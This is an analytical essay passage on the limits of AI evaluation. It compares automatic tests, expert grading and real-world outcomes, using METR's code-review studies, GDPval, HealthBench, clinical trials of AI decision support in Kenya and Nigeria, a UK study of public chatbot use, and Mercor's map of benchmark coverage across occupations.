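Software developers, unlike lawyers and doctors, can check their work with automatic tests, which run a program and confirm that it gives the right results. A comparison of these tests with full human review by the research organisation METR shows how much a partial check can miss.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an AI agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken the developers of two large open-source projects 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the original developer's tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that the projects could have used without changes.

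Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a submission that passed, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. METR calls these estimates very rough, the reviewers weren't the projects' own developers, and the model is long out of date.

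A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), dealt with some of these weaknesses. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code without being told where the code came from. The study covered five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the automatic tests.

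METR adjusted that figure for the maintainers' own inconsistency. It also gave them 47 pieces of human-written code that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore counts a 34% approval rate for a model as 50% of the human standard. It doesn't regard the remaining gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had only one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review.

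METR suspects that similar lessons apply to GDPval-AA. The comparison is imperfect, because GDPval-AA's model graders read the whole deliverable instead of just running a fixed set of tests. But they can also miss things that matter to the person using the work. Even METR's maintainers judged the code before anyone had used it, so their approval rate doesn't reflect bugs that would have appeared later.

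### How a rare disaster affects the savings

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates leave out catastrophic mistakes. By those estimates, a professional who tries GPT-5, reviews its work and redoes the failures saves about $55 on a $361 task. A simple calculation shows how expensive a mistake would have to be to cancel the saving:

break-even cost per error = saving per task ÷ (error rate × share of errors that review misses)

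The illustration rests on four assumptions:

- 1.8% of the model's deliverables contain a catastrophic error, all of them among the work that lost.
- A professional working alone makes no such errors.
- Every error that gets past review costs the same amount.
- The saving stays at $55 however many errors the reviewer catches.

| Share of catastrophic errors that review catches | Break-even cost per error |
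|---|---|
| None | About $3,000 |
| Half | About $6,000 |
| Nine in ten | About $30,000 |
| 99 in 100 | About $300,000 |

If Anna missed the deadline and lost the full exclusion, it would cost her $37,500 at a 15% tax rate. That is more than the break-even cost, even when review catches nine errors in ten. But she would lose the exclusion only if the sale were badly delayed. If the chance of that is one in ten, the expected cost of leaving out the deadline is $3,750.

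Reviewers sometimes catch about nine errors in ten. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of 88%. But a misheard word is often easier to notice because it makes nonsense of the sentence. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Reviewers probably catch fewer than nine in ten faults like Anna's deadline.

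With GPT-5.5's win rate of 84.9% and the same review cost, the saving rises to about $220 a task. If 3% of its losing deliverables are catastrophic, as with GPT-5, the overall rate is about 0.45%, and the break-even cost with no errors caught is nearly $50,000. If 1% of its winning or tied deliverables also contain a catastrophic error that the grader overlooked, the break-even cost falls to about $17,000. It then depends mostly on the rate of overlooked errors, which OpenAI's severity check didn't measure.

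### Why professionals judge work early

Professionals routinely review work before anyone knows how it will turn out. A senior lawyer approves a contract without knowing whether it will lead to a lawsuit, and a partner in an accounting firm signs off on an audit without knowing whether the company will later fail. Outcomes can also be a poor measure of the work, since a patient can die even when the surgeon did everything right.

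Hospital researchers, who have worked on this problem for decades, distinguish outcomes, such as deaths, from process measures, such as whether heart attack patients received the recommended drugs. In *Detecting differences in quality of care*, Mant and Hicks calculated how much data each approach would need to tell good hospitals from bad ones. They found that process measures could detect important differences that death rates would miss. *Assessing the quality of care*, a journal editorial on their work, explains that even large differences in the use of proven treatments led to relatively small differences in death rates, so finding the worse hospital from death rates would take several years of data.

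Outcomes also depend on things the hospital doesn't control. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) lists the mix of patients, how staff collect data, chance and the quality of care as possible causes of a difference in outcomes. *Composite measures of quality of health care* gives cancer coming back as an example of an outcome that happens too late to be a useful measure.

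AI deliverables would raise the same difficulty. Suppose one model makes a catastrophic error in 1.8% of its deliverables and another in 0.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would have to follow about 2,600 deliverables from each model until the consequences were known, but GDPval's gold subset has 220 tasks.

The hospital research gives only limited support to expert grading, because Mant and Hicks used treatments that trials had already shown to save lives. A hospital that gave those treatments more often could therefore expect fewer deaths. GDPval has no equivalent evidence that the contracts its graders prefer lead to fewer disputes. Some of HealthBench's rubric criteria rest on such evidence, for example a penalty for recommending a drug known to be dangerous, but many are based on physicians' opinions about what a good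 reply contains.

Even well-founded process measures can be poor guides to outcomes. HealthDay's *Hospital Ratings Do Not Always Indicate Patient Outcomes* reports on a study of heart attack care at 962 American hospitals, which found only a weak association between giving the recommended drugs and how patients fared. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, a systematic review of 36 studies, found conflicting results. In one of those studies, hospitals that followed recommended practice more closely had lower death rates, but in another they did not. The drugs still work, but a hospital's score for prescribing them is a poor measure of the rest of its care.

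### Ways to catch more of the hidden faults

One remedy is to give dangerous errors more weight, including errors of omission. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from 100 cases in which family doctors and other generalists had asked specialists for advice. AI models suggested a wide range of actions for each case, and physicians reduced these to 4,249 in total. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 means leaving the action out could cause severe harm, 1 means taking it could do so, and 4 to 6 means either choice could be reasonable.

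Individual models made potentially severe errors in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A grader may not notice these because, as Wu and colleagues put it, "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive". Checking the answer against a list of actions makes omissions easy to count.

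The physicians were still estimating harm, though, rather than observing it. The model grader also often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it, which probably makes some models look more dangerous than they would be if a sensible doctor used them.

GDPval could adopt a simpler version by asking graders, in every comparison, whether either deliverable would be dangerous to use. This would add only a minute or two to each review, and it would cover the winning deliverables and the professionals' own work.

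Asking graders about dangerous errors is useful only if they can find them, which researchers can test by planting some. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. For instance, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured, and no system flagged its absence.

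Results are similar in other fields. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems caught 71% of planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine learning papers. Two models tuned to review machine learning papers caught fewer than 3% of the errors in that field.

These studies tested AI reviewers, but a benchmark could test its human experts in the same way, by planting errors in the work they grade. GDPval's graders reported factual errors in 2.2% of GPT-5's deliverables. If they caught 60% of planted factual errors, that would suggest a true figure of about 3.7%. Litvak proposes a correction of this kind, but notes that it fails for errors that nobody ever catches.

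Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters checked 50 contradictions that an AI model had written into research papers and found that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. A grader's success with planted errors therefore probably overstates how well they do on real work. Researchers should also count false alarms, which Litvak did not. The system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments, and nobody checked how many of the others were right.

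Benchmarks could also report how long an expert needs before they would sign the work themselves. A reviewer can trace a total in a minute if a spreadsheet has working formulas, but may have to rebuild the same spreadsheet if its numbers were pasted in. The two versions could look identical in print and win the same comparisons. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research on AI-drafted replies in which the main concern was time, since a doctor who has to correct a draft may save no time by using it. A short review can also mean the reviewer was careless, so some of the deliverables used to measure review time should contain planted errors.

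Delayed follow-up is the only remedy that can reveal faults like the discontinued rent index. Researchers could keep a set of deliverables that people had used and check after a year or two which tax returns the authorities had challenged and which contracts had led to disputes. Trials that observe real outcomes already do this over shorter periods. The models would be obsolete by the time a two-year study ended, as GPT-5 was within months. But the study would still show which of the graders' verdicts had predicted later problems, and researchers could use that to improve the grading of later models.

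## Evidence from AI in actual use

Benchmark graders judge work before anyone has relied on it. A few studies have examined what happens when people in clinics and offices use AI advice. The most informative are in medicine, where clinics already keep detailed records and can phone patients afterwards.

### Fewer errors in the notes

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, patients usually see a clinical officer, who is not a doctor but has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit, but the officer makes every decision. A green rating means no concerns, yellow comes with advice, and red is a warning that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

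*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the officers at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table gives the results for the main study period.

| What the physicians judged | Fall in errors | Errors avoided per 100 visits |
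|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 8.8 |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7.2 |

By these figures, physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it. But when Penda called patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those treated without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those treated with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda reached only about 39% of patients.

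Many complaints seen at a clinic clear up regardless of treatment, which may be why so many errors had little visible effect. The physicians also counted faults such as leaving out follow-up advice, which might not affect how a patient feels a week later.

The physicians saw only the notes, so they could not tell whether officers had examined patients more thoroughly or just recorded more of what they did. For example, an officer might listen to a child's chest, forget to write it down, and add it after an alert, which would improve the notes without changing the child's care. History and examination errors fell the most, which fits better note-taking, though the alerts may also have led officers to ask more questions.

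Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.22 to 0.29. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between two groups, so this doesn't undermine the result. A preference for fuller notes shared by the physicians would be a more serious problem.

OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. It also had two of its models grade the notes. On history and examination, GPT-4.1 came within one point of a physician's rating 87% of the time, while two physicians came that close 78% of the time. But by GPT-4.1's ratings, history errors fell by 46.5% and treatment errors by 21.5%, compared with 31.8% and 12.7% by the physicians' ratings. The margins of error don't overlap in either case. GPT-4.1 may have favoured notes that followed the advice, which another OpenAI model had written.

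### What happened to the patients

A later trial at Penda used patients' health as its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly gave AI Consult to 52 clinical officers and withheld it from 51, then analysed the results for 9,347 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had helped Penda develop the tool but had no part in running the trial.

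Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. A patient counted as a treatment failure if they came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. There were 102 treatment failures in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 in the other group (2.0%).

After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment can reverse a small unadjusted difference when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. The best estimate is that the tool prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more.

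The trial rules out a large benefit over two weeks, but not a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

Experts also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Users of the AI tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, for treatment plan and for completeness. However, the specific decisions that the researchers could count differed little between the groups. Among patients with a fever, 42% of the AI group and 46% of the other group were treated correctly with regard to antibiotics. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults in the AI group and 5.5% in the other group. Neither difference was significant, and only 315 patients had a fever, but neither result suggests that care improved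 as much as the notes did.

Part of the explanation may be that officers often didn't follow the advice. The experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. A benchmark like HealthBench scores everything the model writes, including advice that wouldn't benefit a patient because the officer wouldn't use it.

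Some benefits would also take longer than two weeks to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard an unusual sound through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A child sent home with an undetected heart defect might well have seemed fine on day 14, though one case can't show how often the tool helps.

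The trial's main result still depended partly on physicians reading written accounts. Two members of an expert panel reviewed a summary of each reported problem and decided whether it was a treatment failure and whether it was related to the original visit. This reflects the consequences for patients much more directly than grading notes does, because the panel was reviewing problems that had already happened. But whether a prescription was inappropriate is still a matter of opinion, unlike whether a patient was admitted to hospital.

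### Reviewers who had met the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in Kano, Nigeria, that compared physicians who had only read the notes with physicians who had examined the patient. A health worker with a three-year diploma first saw each patient and wrote a care plan. An AI model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later graded both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

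The health workers said the AI tool had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians who had treated the patients found errors in about 64% of the original plans, and the AI feedback lowered that figure by only 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points.

Three academic physicians also reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients and were much more impressed. The table shows the effect of AI feedback, in percentage points, as each group judged it for those 59 patients.

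| Judgement | Academic physicians | Treating physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plan risks short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plan risks long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Plan is the less harmful of the two | +25.4 | −7.1 |

All four effects were significant for the academic physicians, but none were for the treating physicians. The 59 cases were not typical, because the researchers chose ones where the treating physician had seen serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans. This selection affects how far the results apply to other patients, but it doesn't explain why the two groups of physicians disagreed about the same cases.

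Most of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI feedback led health workers to do more about it, and the academic physicians gave them more credit for that than the treating physicians did. The treating physicians may have thought that a patient who had come about something else wouldn't keep taking the pills. Either group could be right. The treating physicians knew the patients, but the academic physicians had more training, and the main benefit of treating high blood pressure is preventing strokes and heart attacks years later.

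Laboratory tests gave a partial answer that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Abaluck and colleagues offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not a health worker had ordered them. The AI feedback led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urinary infection tests, with one positive result for each condition, and to drop 31 malaria tests, 30 of which were negative. Fewer needless malaria tests are an improvement, but the feedback did not significantly increase the number of sick patients that health workers found.

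Neither the AI feedback nor the health workers' plans affected anyone's treatment, so the experiment can't show what would have happened to patients. It does show that reading the notes can give a more favourable picture than examining the patient. HealthBench graders are in the same position as the academic physicians, since they have no patient to examine.

### Grades and outcomes for the same work

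The most direct test of expert grading would be to check whether individual pieces of work with better grades later had better results. None of these studies reports that comparison. Korom and colleagues and Agweyu and colleagues both graded notes and telephoned patients, but they compared the AI group with the other group and did not report whether patients with the best-rated notes did better than those with the worst-rated ones.

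Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the data needed for such a test, including the experts' ratings of the 2,000 visits and the patients' outcomes, within a year of publication. At a failure rate of about 2%, those visits would include only about 40 treatment failures. With half of the notes rated good and half rated poor, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the link only if failures were about two and a half times as common after the poorly rated visits.

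A link between the quality of notes and patients' health would also be hard to interpret. A patient with confusing symptoms is more likely to get a poor note and more likely to stay ill, even if the note has no effect on their health. But officers may write their most careful notes about their sickest patients, which would hide a real benefit. Researchers would have to compare patients who were about equally ill when they arrived.

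### When the public uses a chatbot

Members of the public have no training to help them filter a chatbot's advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK a written scenario, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

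| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people without one of these chatbots did just as well at choosing care and better at naming relevant conditions. Their odds of naming at least one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of chatbot users did so, about 47% of the people without a chatbot would have.

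Users' final answers often missed conditions that the chatbots could identify. When the researchers gave a chatbot the whole scenario, it nearly always named a relevant condition. In conversations with people, it did so only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Even when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, users often left it out of their final answer. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

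Small differences in wording also changed the chatbot's advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on medical exam questions about the same topics. The exam scores were mostly higher than the scores with real users and largely uncorrelated with them. The models also did better when an AI model played the patient than they did with real users, and the simulated results only weakly predicted how real users would do.

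The study is strong evidence against relying on exam scores, but weaker evidence against HealthBench, which it didn't test. HealthBench rubrics can reward a model for asking about missing symptoms, which exam questions can't. But HealthBench grades a single reply, so it can't show whether the user would answer the question, understand the advice or follow it.

The participants were also acting out a scenario. Someone with a terrible headache knows where it hurts and has more reason to read the reply carefully, though pain and fear could make them worse at describing it. The models tested are old, and newer ones probably ask better questions. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, and that the share of health replies its monitoring flagged for a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. That drop is encouraging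 about the replies, but the chatbots in the UK study could already give most of the right answers, and a count of factual errors doesn't show whether users now choose the right care.

### What usage figures can show

For office work, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published on 2 December, compares GDPval results with the behaviour of business users of ChatGPT. Between April and November, requests per active user to OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models rose 3.5 times, while total requests per user rose 1.4 times, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

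Across 19 types of department, such as engineering and sales, the advanced models' share of use tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval (correlation 0.34).

The relationship is weak, with differences in GDPval gains accounting for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments (the square of the correlation). With only 19 departments, the margin of error for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, which includes zero. The researchers conclude that benchmarks may help forecast use but leave out many of the things that influence it.

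Even a strong correlation would not show that GDPval gains caused the growth in use. OpenAI may work hardest on the tasks its customers already want done, and scores and use would then rise together even if no one's work improved. Staff may also switch models because of company policy or curiosity.

Heavy use also doesn't prove that the work is good. If an analyst asks for a budget, finds a wrong total and sends three more requests to get it fixed, the error has raised usage from one request to four. The Kano experiment suggests that people can also be wrong about what helps them. Its health workers praised the AI feedback after nearly every visit, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw almost no improvement. Usage figures are still good evidence that people want a product, and repeated use over months is better evidence of that than a first trial.

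In Mercor's test of 12 accountants, Claude Opus 5 cost $0.21 for each rubric criterion it met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants at the median wage. Barton observes that, despite this gap, AI has added little, if anything, to productivity growth in US statistics. A model can be 49 times cheaper on a self-contained task but save a company far less overall, because reviewing its work takes time and the task may be a small part of the job.

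A business could learn more by running a trial like Penda's. Agweyu and colleagues measured time and money as well as health. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, the AI cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower with it. An accounting firm could give a model to a random half of its tax staff, then compare the hours spent on each return and the number of returns that clients or the tax authority sent back. The results would apply only to that firm, but they would measure the model's effect on finished work, which win rates and request counts cannot measure.

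### Jobs that no benchmark covers

Most occupations have no such experiment, and many have no suitable benchmark either. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to the occupations and tasks in O\*NET, the US government database that GDPval's designers also used. It counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks appears in five or more benchmark prompts. By that standard, the benchmarks cover 208 of 923 occupations and about 5% of tasks (924 of 18,797).

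| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

The standard is low. Five prompts are too few to measure a model's skill at a task with any precision, and an occupation counts as covered even if the benchmarks test only one of its many tasks.

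In other ways, the map makes coverage look worse than it is. Mercor included only public benchmarks that test AI agents and still have room for higher scores, so an occupation can be blank because models have already mastered its benchmark. Many of the gaps are also in physical work, which tests of documents and spreadsheets wouldn't be expected to cover. The 12 most office-based and professional job families contain 541 occupations, of which 193 (about 36%) are covered, compared with 23% of occupations overall. The other ten families, which include construction, farming and transport, contain 382 occupations, of which only 15 are covered.

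Counting occupations also gives a rare job the same weight as a common one. GDPval's 44 occupations are a small share of the 923, but their total wages are high, which is a good reason to care about its scores. Those scores still don't estimate how well models would do in the other occupations, because a model's success at legal memos is weak evidence of how well it would plan a lesson for a difficult class.

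O\*NET's list of tasks is incomplete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) describes a Stanford project in which people in six occupations described what they do all day. They mentioned 79 tasks that O\*NET lacks, or about 13 per occupation, while O\*NET lists an average of about 20 per occupation. If other occupations have similar gaps and benchmarks cover none of the missing tasks, the share of tasks covered falls from 5% to about 3%. The same gaps could have affected OpenAI's choice of occupations for GDPval.

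Mercor benefits from drawing attention to these gaps because it offers to fill them, and the map includes its own APEX benchmarks. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, partly to expand its evaluation business. But the benchmarks are public, so a researcher with no financial interest in the gaps could repeat the count, add the benchmarks that Mercor left out and weight each occupation by the number of people who do it.
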